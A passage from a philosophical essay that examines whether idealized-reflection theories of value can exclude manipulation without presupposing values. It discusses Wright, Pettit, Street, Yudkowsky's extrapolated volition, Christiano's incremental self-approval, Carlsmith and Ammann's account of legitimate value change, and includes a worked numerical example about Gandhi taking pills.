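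Requiring the judge to have the right principles violates independence, because we can't tell who has the right principles about insensitivity without knowing something about which remarks are insensitive. It also violates substantiality, since it is hard to see how a judge with all the right principles, facts and logic could go wrong. The requirement to consider everything "morally relevant" has a similar fault. Wright concluded that whether someone is well placed to make a moral judgment is partly, and "irreducibly, a moral question".

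A theorist could try to describe the ideal judge without using moral words. *Moral Facts and Suitably Informed Subjects* (McGonigal, 2005) discusses Alison Denham's attempt, in which the ideal judge is fully informed and can imagine other people's concerns as they feel from the inside. This description is specific enough not to be trivial. But a sadist might imagine a widow's feelings perfectly and enjoy them, so the description would need a further condition to exclude him.

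McGonigal objects instead that colour-blind people can learn which things are red from people who see red, but nobody could learn this from observers who don't exist. Denham thinks nobody has ever been fully informed in the way her theory requires, so we have never met anyone whose moral judgments could teach us. McGonigal considers the reply that some people may be in the ideal position without anyone being able to know it, but then we couldn't tell whose judgments to trust. Cloudy summer days, by contrast, are common, and people have had plenty of practice judging colours on them.

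### Applying the test to "unmanipulated"

A provisional equation for Owen Wingrave might be that if he reflects while informed, attentive and unmanipulated, then soldiering is worth his valuing if and only if he judges that it is. Whether this passes the tests of independence and substantiality depends on what "unmanipulated" means. If it means that nobody has operated on his brain, drugged him or kept him awake, it is definite and presupposes nothing about soldiering. Mele's condition that nobody has bypassed his capacities passes for the same reason. Barnhill's definition fails independence because it mentions Owen's interests, which his reflection was supposed to settle. A definition that mentions fitting emotions also fails independence if we have to decide whether Owen should feel ashamed of disappointing his family. Defining "unmanipulated" as "free of anything that would lead him astray"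 fails substantiality.

The versions that pass exclude the surgeon and the cult's sleepless nights, but not the egoist novel or Edgar's upbringing. I can't find a version that excludes all four and still passes.

Ideal conditions can include a standard of reasoning without assuming the answer, provided that the theory isn't also trying to explain that standard. In *Constructivism About Reasons*, Southwood distinguishes local accounts, which explain one kind of reason, from global accounts, which explain all of them. He adds that an account of what one kind of reason consists in can't rely on truths about reasons of that kind. A theory that explains only what is worth wanting may therefore assume that people have reason to answer objections to their beliefs, but a theory that explains all reasons has to explain that one too.

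Wright faced a problem much like manipulation when he applied his test to intentions. People seem to have special authority about what they intend, as long as they aren't deceiving themselves. But there are endless ways to deceive oneself, so requiring a person to avoid them all comes close to requiring whatever it takes to be right. Wright replaces the requirement with a presumption that people are right about their own intentions unless their behavior gives evidence of self-deception.

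We could likewise presume that people are unmanipulated until we have evidence that they aren't. This would work for a cult member who says she wants to stay but keeps packing her suitcase. It would not help with the altruist who read the egoist novel, because she now says she cares only about herself and acts that way. Wright's presumption also has a justification that this one lacks. We could hardly make sense of a woman as having intentions at all if she deceived herself about nearly everything, but we could easily make sense of a whole village of indoctrinated people.

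### Pettit and the navy coat

Philip Pettit starts with how people correct one another when they disagree, rather than with a list of good conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can use the word "red" correctly without any idea of normal conditions, because theorists can find those conditions in people's habits of correction. He worked out the details in "A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions" (1999).

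Suppose two sisters disagree about whether a coat is black or navy. They assume that something explains the disagreement, rather than concluding that the coat is black for one of them and navy for the other. They discover that one saw it under the lamps in the shop while the other saw it by the window. They then discount the judgment made under the lamps.

The sisters could have restored agreement by discounting daylight instead. But discounting lamplight will prevent more disagreements over the years, because the coat looks different under different shops' lamps, whereas people who see it in daylight mostly agree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. In Pettit's theory, a factor is unfavourable if discounting it would maximize expected long-term convergence, and conditions are good when they are free of such factors. The sisters can therefore decide which light to discount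 without first knowing the coat's real colour.

This seems to meet Wright's independence and substantiality conditions, because it defines good conditions by their role in a practice. It also identifies some bad influences on values. After a night of singing, the recruiter's students agree that their families don't matter, but once they have slept, they disagree with what they said. If their rested opinions stay much the same from week to week, discounting what they think when exhausted will reduce disagreement without anyone having to decide how much families matter.

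The theory can also handle manipulation by surgery if there are several surgeons. If ten surgeons each operated on their patients to make them devoted to that surgeon, the result would be ten groups with conflicting loyalties, and discounting the surgery would remove the conflict. This may be part of why we distrust influences that could have convinced us of anything, since they tend to convince different people of different things.

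### When people explain a disagreement differently

The sisters both know that lamps affect how colours look, but people who disagree about values often also disagree about what explains their disagreement. Suppose two neighbours argue about mercy killing. The religious neighbour thinks the other can't appreciate the sanctity of life because he has never prayed. He thinks she can't appreciate the case for ending suffering because her parents taught her not to question the church. Each has found a factor that might explain the disagreement, and discounting either one might lead to agreement.

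Under Pettit's criterion, the neighbours should discount whichever factor they expect to yield more convergence when discounted. But their expectations will differ because they disagree about what prayer does to people. A sociologist might be able to make a neutral forecast, perhaps by finding out how many people could be persuaded to pray regularly. We could learn from that forecast which way of reaching agreement was more practical, but it is hard to see why this should show which neighbour's judgment is distorted.

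Some moral disagreements may also involve no distortion. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, suggests that people can disagree about sexual morality, animals, suicide or mercy killing without anyone being ignorant or irrational. He compares morality with comedy. When two people disagree about whether a joke is funny, we may hesitate to say that either opinion is true. If some moral disagreements are like this, discounting a cause of disagreement could increase agreement without correcting anyone's mistake.

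In a 2002 paper with Frank Jackson, Pettit accepted that observers might not converge on any property under favourable conditions, in which case his method would identify nothing. For manipulation, this would mean that there is sometimes no fact about whether an influence distorted someone's values. That may be true of the egoist novel, but it leaves the theorist without a rule for whether to admit the novel.

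### When one influence produces the agreement

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 800 went to schools that taught obedience as the highest value, and all 800 believe it is. The other 200 grew up abroad, and 150 of them reject the idea while 50 accept it. If we discount the views of those who went to the schools, three-quarters of the remaining people agree that obedience is not the highest value. If we instead discount the views of those who grew up abroad, everyone left agrees that it is. Judging distortion by how much agreement remains would therefore lead us to treat a foreign childhood, rather than the schooling, as the distorting factor.

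Pettit could reply that *long-term* convergence covers many countries and generations. If other regimes' schools teach loyalty to other leaders, then such schools cause a great deal of disagreement overall, and we should discount them all. This reply is good, but it only works while manipulators compete with each other. If one regime ran every school in the world, or someone put an obedience drug in everyone's water, people could agree completely, and there would be no disagreement to give us a reason to discount the schools or the drug.

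We could deal with the drug by tying the standard to people as they are now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Railton and others do this for colour. On their view, grass would still be green if a change in our brains made it look red, because its colour depends on how it looks to normal people *as they actually are*. Similarly, we could say that the drug would distort people's values because people today would discount its effects, even if nobody would afterwards.

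But a standard tied to people's actual attitudes protects whatever attitudes they have when the standard is set. Simon Blackburn remarks that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would not make it permissible, and would only show that everybody had deteriorated. The standard could give this result if we are kind to animals now. A society that already maltreated them could use the same method to conclude that a future generation's kindness was a distortion.

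When people agree about the coat, we value their agreement because we assume the coat itself produces it. We can object that the drug would have produced agreement whatever the truth was, but only on the evidential reading. On the constitutive reading, we need another reason to care where the agreement came from.

### Why idealize if there is nothing to track?

David Enoch pressed this question in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He thinks excluding bad conditions makes sense when they might lead us away from a truth, just as we charge a watch's battery so that it shows the right time. If our responses instead create the truth, he doubts that we have any good reason to prefer some conditions to others.

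Sobel sets out the alternative defences of idealization that Enoch considers. A theorist might say that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch replies that many theories could give plausible results, so this one needs some other reason in its favour. Lewis suggested that ordinary practice supplies the reason, since people already trust a desire more when they can vividly imagine what they want. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that imagination helps them discover values that were already there. But he concedes that a theorist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value may be able to keep the practice and drop the assumption. This is a large concession, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as roughly this kind of revision.

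Sobel's own answer is the accuracy norm behind his ice cream test. He also doubts that defenders of full information chose that condition to get the results they favor, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch thinks subjectivists should rely on people's actual desires by default, since they want to connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and that it would be very odd to refuse their advice on the ground that any desires it produced would be threateningly alien.

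I think Sobel's answer succeeds for false beliefs and unfamiliar experiences, and it may also cover the surgeon's case. Sobel gives authority to desires that accurate information creates or sustains. Lonnie-Plus has accurate information about the surgeon, but his devotion doesn't depend on it, since he would be just as devoted if the surgeon were a different sort of man. We can therefore discount his devotion without deciding whether the surgeon deserves it. But applied strictly, this test would also count against a father's love for his son, which may not depend on what the son is like.

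The norm doesn't help us exclude the egoist novel. The altruist's new desires arose as she thought about accurate descriptions of her life and other people's, so Sobel has given no reason to discount them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith offers a different reason to idealize. He wants to allow that people can be wrong about what to value, and idealization puts some distance between their present attitudes and the truth. But the surgeon's operation would create that distance too, so we need a reason to prefer one kind of distance to another.

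Enoch's challenge is therefore strongest against non-manipulation conditions that require more than accuracy. Someone who wants to exclude the novel could say that it leads the altruist away from what is worth valuing, but this assumes a truth about value that she could get wrong. They could instead say that her new values aren't her own. This doesn't assume such a truth, but the novel is as hard a case for theories of autonomy as it is for theories of manipulation.

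### A dilemma for constructivists

Constructivists turn the idea of idealized reflection into a general theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that if there are any normative truths, these aren't independent of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions.

Southwood explains the usual model for specifying conditions without assuming the answer, which is Rawls's example of gambling. If people make a series of fair bets, the result is fair whoever ends up with the money. Rawls added that the bets must be voluntary and that nobody may cheat. Even this example therefore has a condition against manipulation, but the condition is harmless because the rules of a game can define cheating without specifying who should win. In poker, for instance, players may mislead each other about their cards but may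 not hide an ace. Reflection has no agreed rules of this kind, and Owen's friend and family would disagree about whether an appeal to his honour was legitimate or manipulative.

In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Russ Shafer-Landau presents constructivists with a dilemma. Suppose they say that an act is wrong if people deliberating under certain conditions would condemn it. If those conditions include being fair and kind, then some moral truths hold before the deliberation starts, and the theory hasn't explained them. If the conditions are non-moral, the people deliberating might all be like Edgar, and nothing guarantees that they will condemn things that are plainly wrong.

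Southwood's account suggests that the first half of the dilemma threatens only some constructivists. Rawls can start from the general idea that a just society is impartial and use his procedure to work out what particular institutions should be like. Southwood calls this a *normative* explanation, which may start from truths of the kind it explains, unlike a *constitutive* explanation of what justice is. We could therefore learn a lot about what fairness requires from idealized reflection among fair-minded people, but we couldn't use it to explain to a doubter why fairness matters.

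Christine Korsgaard argues that reflection would not lead rational people to the wrong results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her argument, nothing would have value for us without our capacity for rationality, which she calls our humanity. Anyone who values anything must therefore value humanity, in other people as well as in themselves. On this view, a member of the Mafia fails as a rational agent because he could not justify his way of life by principles that apply to everyone.

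If this argument worked, theorists of reflection could exclude cruelty through a standard of reasoning, without a value baseline. Critics reply that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A forged painting may be worth a fortune only because buyers are gullible, but that doesn't make gullibility valuable. Korsgaard answers that some principles define the activity of reasoning, just as providing shelter is part of being a house. Many critics still suspect that she assumed the value of humanity from the start. Her theory also treats reasons against manipulation as results of good reasoning, so she has to define good reasoning before she can use those reasons to protect it.

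### Street's two kinds of constructivism

Sharon Street accepts that non-moral conditions can lead to terrible conclusions. She distinguishes restricted constructivists, such as Rawls, who test some normative judgments against others that they take for granted, from thoroughgoing constructivists, who take none for granted. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint" of that person's other judgments about reasons. If a torturer's judgments all supported cruelty without conflict, Street would say that he has reason to be cruel.

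This looks like the purest way to avoid a prior standard, but "withstands scrutiny" still needs explaining. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a course handout, presents Street's explanation. Suppose a woman thinks that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street thinks that nobody could hold all three opinions at once in full awareness. So the rule that people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends is part of what it is to value something, not an extra value that Street has added.

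The handout's objection is that this shows only what the woman has reason to do *according to her own judgments*. If Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome, then according to Ann's judgments he has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he really has one. Street needs to assume that people's judgments can give them reasons of their own, even though Ann's can't give Bob reasons. This assumption may be very plausible, but it is still normative.

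Street also needs a way to settle conflicts between a person's judgments. In one of the handout's cases, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street would give priority to the judgment that is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other judgments. This gives a sensible answer about the chilli.

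Letting deeper values override shallower ones would help much less in the case of the revolutionary whose kidnappers tortured her into devotion. If the torture succeeded, devotion to the cause may now be her strongest and most central value. It would then override any wish to see her family again, which would be the shallower judgment. Street says that depth matters because we are asking about this woman's reasons and not somebody else's, but the kidnappers helped determine which of her values are deep.

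### Revising standards and values together

Premise 4 of the five-step argument is that a procedure can't supply the norm it needs to exclude bad influences, because that would be circular. Coherentists, who justify judgments by how well they support one another, reply that this circularity can be harmless. As in reflective equilibrium, people can start with a rough standard and rough values, and use each to correct the other.

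Suppose a woman thinks that advertisements are manipulative if they make people feel guilty. She then realizes that she sponsors a child abroad because of a leaflet that made her feel guilty. She could decide that the leaflet manipulated her and stop paying. Or she could decide that the guilt was deserved, and use that judgment to narrow her standard so that it condemns only appeals to undeserved guilt. She could then use the narrower standard to revise one of her values. For example, she may notice that her mother's complaints about how seldom she visits still count as manipulative, and change her mind about what she owes her mother.

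A circular argument that rests on very few judgments would still be worthless. An admirer of the egoist novel might argue that the novel isn't manipulative because egoism is correct, and that egoism must be correct because unmanipulated readers of the novel accept it. The woman's reasoning is better because it involves many judgments that could have conflicted, and she didn't know in advance which of them would have to change.

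Wright defends something similar for morality as a whole. He thinks moral sensibilities can improve, although people have to use those same sensibilities to judge the improvement. He also suggests that moral truth, on such a view, might be *superassertibility*. A statement is superassertible if some state of information justifies it and it stays justified however much anyone adds to that information or improves it. Unlike full information, this doesn't require us to imagine a final state in which someone knows everything.

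However, an influence that nobody can undo may also produce durable opinions. If every reader of the egoist novel became an egoist for life, their opinion that the novel is enlightening would survive everything they learned afterwards. Wright could reply that becoming unable to reconsider doesn't count as an improvement in someone's information. That is surely right, but this reply uses a standard of good reasoning to decide which opinions have survived properly. It also doesn't cover readers who often reconsider their egoism and always return to it.

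Beliefs about the physical world are easier to check. In Wright's example, the ice on a pond explains why people believe the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why somebody slips on the surface, and why a thermometer there reads zero. A group with mistaken standards for judging ice would eventually slip on it. Wright finds it hard to think of anything a moral fact explains unless someone first appreciates that fact. Cruelty causes pain and fear, but Edgar knows this and doesn't think it counts against cruelty.

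The coherentist answer therefore does without a value-free starting point. The woman with the leaflet needed some view about what she owed to poor children before she could improve her standard of manipulation. She could revise that view later, so she didn't need the permanently fixed value baseline that premise 5 requires. But at each step she relied on some values to decide which influences to trust, and if she had started with very different ones, she might have reached different conclusions.

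This is acceptable on the evidential reading, because people seeking a truth have to start from what they already believe. It is harder to accept for someone who hoped reflection would explain where all value comes from, since every round of it has relied on some value judgments. Owen's friend and family could each spend years adjusting their standards and values until they fit together, and still disagree about those dinners. Wright thinks either side could then fairly accuse the other of a moral failing, but only people with moral commitments could recognize it as one.

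## Letting people's own standards decide

Owen Wingrave's friend and his family may never agree about which parts of those dinners were manipulation. But the values in question are Owen's, and before the dinners he may have thought guilt should play no part in his decision. If so, we could say his family manipulated him whenever they relied on guilt, regardless of what anybody else thinks of it.

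### Extrapolating as people wish

Yudkowsky builds this idea into his proposal with the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He explains that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and traits that the person would want included. The AI system would check whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what his volition recommends. If Fred is jealous of his brother and thinks jealousy is petty, the system would leave out the jealousy, along with anything Fred wants only because of it.

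Another clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. The programmers write a first version, and the system uses it to work out which version people would prefer. If people would rather not have an AI act on their extrapolated wishes, the system turns into something else or shuts down. Yudkowsky wants this option because he thinks programmers have no special moral wisdom and will probably make mistakes.

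The first version can't come from people's wishes in this way, because the system needs it to find out what they wish. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He also accepts that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion, and doesn't mind this as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But that standard doesn't exclude manipulation, because the surgeon's Lonnie-Plus would think a life of running the surgeon's errands was very nice.

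Some people also have no standards to consult. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby probably has no wish to become an adult, and that this plan comes only from its parents and genes. A system that extrapolated each baby from its own wishes might produce something very strange. This is one reason he would start from the wishes of humanity as a whole, so adults' standards would decide what happens to babies.

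A later statement of the theory, *normative extrapolated volition*, presents it as an account of what "right" means. Suppose a man wants revenge on the Capulets. A long talk about what revenge does to societies might change his mind, and so might a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks his brain. The theory separates "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds" by conditions we would endorse.

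*Normative extrapolated volition* also ties what is right for a person to their actual mind at a particular moment, much as Railton ties colour to people as they actually are. If the man imagines taking a pill that would make him want to kill people, he should conclude that he would then want to do something wrong, not that killing would be right. This is a good defence against future tampering, but it doesn't help the revolutionary, because her actual mind is the one her kidnappers produced.

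The conditions people "would endorse" could be the ones they endorse now or the ones they would endorse after better reflection. Carlsmith finds problems with both interpretations.

### Relying on present attitudes

People often have conflicting standards for making up their minds. A woman wondering whether to leave her church may trust argument when she is with her colleagues and prayer when she is with her parents. If she asks which to trust, she will have to answer by arguing or by praying. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who can't agree on a voting procedure to settle the matter by a vote, using the best procedure.

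Carlsmith doubts that she must have some plan for resolving the conflict, even one she can't describe. There may be a fact about what she would do in each possible situation, but it could depend on the weather, what she had for breakfast or which book she read first. If we asked her which of these situations best represented her real plan, her answer might depend on the same kinds of details. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) finds a similar difficulty for machines. It is unclear how a system could learn its final values, those it holds for their own sake, since judging one against another seems to require a further standard.

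Carlsmith asks why a person's views about reflection, even if clear, should take priority over their other attitudes. He imagines someone who wants a co-worker to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Yudkowsky's clause would leave out the first desire because of the second. Most of us would welcome this, but perhaps only because we disapprove of wanting co-workers to suffer. Suppose Edgar, the crime boss's son, occasionally feels sorry for a victim and is ashamed of it. His desire to feel no pity is also a desire about a desire, so the clause would leave out the pity.

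Frankfurt might answer that the desire Edgar is committed to shows where he really stands. That may be the right account of who Edgar is, but it is less clear why it should settle what he should value, since the pity may be the best thing about him. Consistency doesn't seem to settle this either, since Edgar could become consistent by giving up the pity or by giving up the shame. Carlsmith thinks more can be said for treating consistency as a requirement rather than as one value among many, but he doesn't say what.

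His other objection is that if people's present views settled how they should reflect, they could never be wrong about it. In practice, people sometimes reject a method because of where it leads. Someone who had always trusted cool, impartial reasoning might discover that it would eventually lead her to care no more about her own children than about strangers. She might decide that her children should matter less to her, or that impartial reasoning is the wrong way to think about families.

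A defender could say that she is still using her own standards, since she is checking her method against her values. That seems right, and the woman with the charity leaflet did much the same. But then her views about reflection no longer settle the matter by themselves, and we need to know how much weight they have against her love for her children.

The objection is more serious when somebody's method looks plainly foolish. Carlsmith mentions people who would fix their beliefs early and never learn the facts, and people who would happily stare at whirling pixels. If we reply that they wouldn't choose these methods after more thought, we appeal to attitudes they don't have yet.

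### Procedures that approve of themselves

It is circular to define ideal reflection as whatever a person would choose after ideal reflection. A theorist could try to break the circle by requiring only *self-ratification*, meaning that a procedure is acceptable if the person it produces endorses it. This excludes some procedures, such as a drug that made a man gamble away his savings and left him horrified the next morning.

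But very different procedures would pass. The table lists four things that could happen to the altruist, including the novel and the machine that Carlsmith describes.

| What happens to her | What she values most afterwards | Why she is glad it happened |
|---|---|---|
| She spends a year working in a refugee camp | Other people's welfare | She understands better what people there need |
| She reads the egoist novel | Her own welfare | She has stopped giving up her own plans for strangers |
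| She uses the bliss machine | Time in the machine | She could not have imagined such bliss |
| A surgeon rewires her brain | Making paperclips | There will be more paperclips |

The last row shows why Carlsmith thinks self-ratification is so easy to achieve. Once she wants paperclips, she will approve of anything that leads to more of them, including the change that made her want them. The same reasoning works for almost any goal. A manipulator would fail the test only through carelessness, for example by hypnotizing people into believing that hypnosis is always wrong.

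The test can also exclude good influences. A girl might read a lot of philosophy at a very strict school and come to believe that children should never go to such schools. She would condemn the schooling that taught her to think, so the schooling would fail the test.

We could also require her approval *beforehand*. The altruist would refuse the surgery, which is the right result, and she would probably refuse the novel too, since she doesn't want to become an egoist. But suppose a slave owner in 1850 refuses to read a former slave's memoir because he has heard that it turns slave owners into abolitionists, and he doesn't want to become one. If her reason for refusing is good enough, it is hard to see why his isn't. We couldn't insist that he read the memoir to correct his false beliefs about how slaves live if he already knows how they live and simply doesn't care. In that case, the memoir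 might change what he cares about, just as the novel would change what the altruist cares about.

### Improving in small steps

Perhaps all these changes are too large. The altruist has to approve or reject a self who hardly resembles her. She might be a better judge of a self who was only slightly wiser.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) describes how a person could hand over questions about value to an improved self. Indirect normativity, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, means giving an AI system a way of working out what to value instead of a list of values. In Christiano's version, we imagine an exact simulation of a human being in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopt whatever values it eventually decides on. The simulated person would have far more time than we do and would not be in danger, so they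 could do the philosophy for us. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

In response to Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggested that we could avoid relying on self-ratification by taking "baby steps", where each self has to approve the change that produces the next. Owen as he is now (S₀) is tired and might approve of a night's sleep. The rested Owen (S₁) might approve of reading some soldiers' diaries, and the better-informed Owen (S₂) might approve of a month's discussion with people who disagree with him. Self-ratification requires approval only from the self at the end. Under Christiano's proposal, the surgeon couldn't operate on anyone who objected beforehand, even if they would be grateful afterwards.

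This seems sensible for the first few steps. Christiano regards it as a useful rule of thumb rather than a definition of what is good. He thinks the simple version stops helping much once it has fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, because the remaining questions about which improvements are best are hard. He adds that even apparently simple steps involve value judgments. People have conflicting desires, and an early step can strengthen some at the expense of others, much as a new voting rule can shift power within a group. A night's sleep might favour Owen's cautious side over his passionate one. We usually assume this is an improvement, but somebody who admires passion might disagree.

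It is also unclear when to stop checking. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and another ten spending a thousand years checking whether each step was a mistake. He asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checkers. On the evidential reading, this is an ordinary practical problem, and we can stop when more checking no longer seems worth the trouble. On the constitutive reading, the place where we stop determines what is valuable, so we need a reason for stopping there and not one step later.

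### Gandhi and the pills

A thought experiment about Gandhi shows how small steps can go wrong. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a mass murderer. He accepts because one per cent is not much and he could save many lives with the money, and then he receives the same offer again.

We can make the example more precise with some invented numbers. Suppose the first few pills only make Gandhi irritable while the last few make him extremely dangerous, so that the original Gandhi would put the total harm of taking *n* pills at *n*² units. The *n*th pill then adds 2*n* − 1 units of harm. Each payment does 60 units of good. But the pills also make him care less about harm, so that after *k* pills he gives it only (1 − *k*/100) of the weight he gave it originally. He will therefore take the *n*th pill if

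(1 − (*n* − 1)/100) × (2*n* − 1) < 60.

The left side rises from 1 for the first pill to 50.5 for the fifty-first, then falls to about 2 for the hundredth. Since it never reaches 60, Gandhi takes all hundred pills. By the original Gandhi's values, this does 10,000 units of harm and only 6,000 units of good. He would have wanted to stop after thirty pills, because the thirty-first adds 61 units of harm.

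So even if each self approves of the next, the first may be appalled by the last. Nobody deceived or threatened Gandhi, and he knew exactly what every pill would do.

If Gandhi saw this coming, he could sign a contract to stop after thirty pills. But once he had taken them, he would want to get out of the contract, because the next pill would seem worth taking by his new standards. Holding him to it would give the original Gandhi authority over his later selves. We may well want that, but it brings back the problems with relying on present attitudes.

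A theorist could also require the first self to approve of the final result as well as the first step. This would stop Gandhi, but it might also stop a great deal of moral progress. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have "a veto over the future". He imagines showing the United States of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects that something about the distant future would horrify us too, however good that future was.

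Americans in 1800 might have accepted many of the small changes that led to the world of 2000, while rejecting the result. Gandhi might also accept a series of small changes and reject where they led. We think that Americans became better and that Gandhi would become worse, but it is hard to explain the difference without mentioning racism and murder. Americans' views did change partly because people learned that racist beliefs were false, but someone could know every relevant fact and still object to interracial marriage.

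Yudkowsky suggests a compromise based on *distance*, his term for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. He would give distant selves more power to prevent things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but probably doesn't justify filling our lives with cheesecake.

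This would make a mistake less harmful if an AI system acted on people's extrapolated wishes. But we still couldn't tell whether the remote selves want something because they learned more about cheesecake or because they took too many pills. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. A judge from 1800 might reject the society we have today.

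### Being able to stop

In 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann proposed an account of legitimate value change that depends more on control than on approval. She asks how far people determine the process themselves, and how far they remain able to slow, halt or redirect it. She means this to be a procedural test, and borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, even if its policies are poor.

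She illustrates the account with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens carefully for several weeks and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video recommender system starts showing him videos about it, and a few weeks later he is obsessed.

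All three end up with the same value, so our different reactions to them can't depend on whether jazz is worth loving. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is largely legitimate, because he wanted it and could have stopped going to concerts at any time, and Elsa's is largely illegitimate, because the cult undermined her ability to direct what was happening. Finley is in between. He never set out to like jazz, and the company behind the software wants his attention and may have made the videos hard to resist, but he could probably have closed the app. Ammann's account allows for such cases because she thinks legitimacy may come in degrees, though she offers it only as a starting point.

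Daniel had to buy his tickets before he valued jazz. Ammann relies here on Callard's account of *aspiration*, the effort to acquire a value one only partly grasps. Callard calls an aspirant's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a good the aspirant can't yet fully appreciate. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something was one such reason.

A cult recruit can aspire too, but Ammann can ask whether the recruit is still able to leave, so her test excludes Elsa's cult better than aspiration alone does. It works less well against Gandhi's pills, because he chooses each pill himself and could stop at any time. Likewise, the altruist can stop reading the egoist novel at any point. If we say that Gandhi isn't really able to stop because he no longer sees why he should, we are saying that he ought to see it.

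The test may also exclude too much. Parents can't halt the process once their baby is born, and many come to care about very different things, but hardly anyone thinks this makes their love for the child illegitimate. One of Ammann's critics made a similar point using the example of a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. The critic thought an irreversible change could be acceptable if both the person as they are now and a wiser future version of them would endorse it. Ammann replied that there might be several wiser versions, and that nobody knows what they would endorse. Her standard would probably forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepts that it would mean missing some good changes, but she thinks ignoring legitimacy would risk something much worse.

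Another critic doubted that Elsa's case was so unusual, because people tend to take on the values of any group they join. At first they only pretend to hold these values, but pretending is hard to keep up, so they gradually come to hold them. The critic considered a physical test instead, under which anything that rearranges a person's brain is illegitimate. But antidepressants can change what someone values, and most people think it is fine to take them voluntarily. Taking them voluntarily doesn't seem to make the result legitimate, though, if a patient has a rare reaction that leaves her with delusions. The critic then suggested that the person must have approved of the predictable effects, and offered the Gandhi pills as a problem for that suggestion.

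People can also remain able to change course but stop noticing reasons to do so. Ammann discusses what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value collapse", in which putting a value into simple, explicit terms narrows what people notice. A student may arrive at university wanting to become wise and curious, and then pay more and more attention to her grades. She could take a fascinating course with a harsh marker, but it no longer occurs to her. Ammann therefore thinks people need to be able to notice and correct their mistakes, which seems right. But we count the student's narrow focus as a mistake because we think there is more to education than grades. If she had become so interested in philosophy that she stopped noticing her grades, fewer people would say anything had gone wrong.

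Ammann also defends the value of self-determination itself. Following Kant, she argues that people who want to be free to develop their own values should want others to have the same freedom. People designing a society without knowing their place in it, as Rawls imagined, would also protect this freedom, she argues. Adapting John Stuart Mill, she argues that people should keep room to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable. These are good arguments for how a society should treat its members. They also show that her account starts from a value, though people with very different tastes in music could share it.

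### Asking other people which change is wiser

Since each person's judgment may be compromised, we could ask many people to assess one another's changes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A language model interviewed participants about what they thought it was important to pay attention to in a particular situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged whether people who had moved from one value to another had become wiser. The judgments form a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one value to another means that participants tended to see the move as a gain in wisdom. An AI system could use the graph to decide which value should guide its answer in that situation.

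A test of the method used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% of the participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided beforehand who the experts were.

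This is a promising way to find a standard for a system that many people will use. It doesn't require a theory of wisdom, because participants decide for themselves what counts as wise. It also avoids self-ratification, since people can judge changes they haven't gone through themselves. But schooling can shape participants' ideas of wisdom. If we ran the same study in the country where most adults had gone to schools that taught obedience, the arrows might well point towards obedience, and participants might think the graph was perfectly fair. Their satisfaction would show that they found the process acceptable, which matters politically, but not that the process had corrected for the schools' influence.

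The same three researchers later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which calls for "thick" models of value that would help AI systems distinguish lasting values from passing preferences. It argues that AI systems and institutions can be aligned with what people value without imposing a particular vision of human flourishing.

### Choosing a standard

Carlsmith thinks the search for an authoritative idealized self must eventually end in a choice. He imagines someone who already has full information and is deciding what to do. The answer "whatever you would do with full information" doesn't help her, because she still has to decide. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Ruth Chang, he calls it *passive* to always try to match an existing standard, even if that standard is only what some better version of oneself would want. Carlsmith thinks a person must at some point be *active*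 and create a standard by choosing it.

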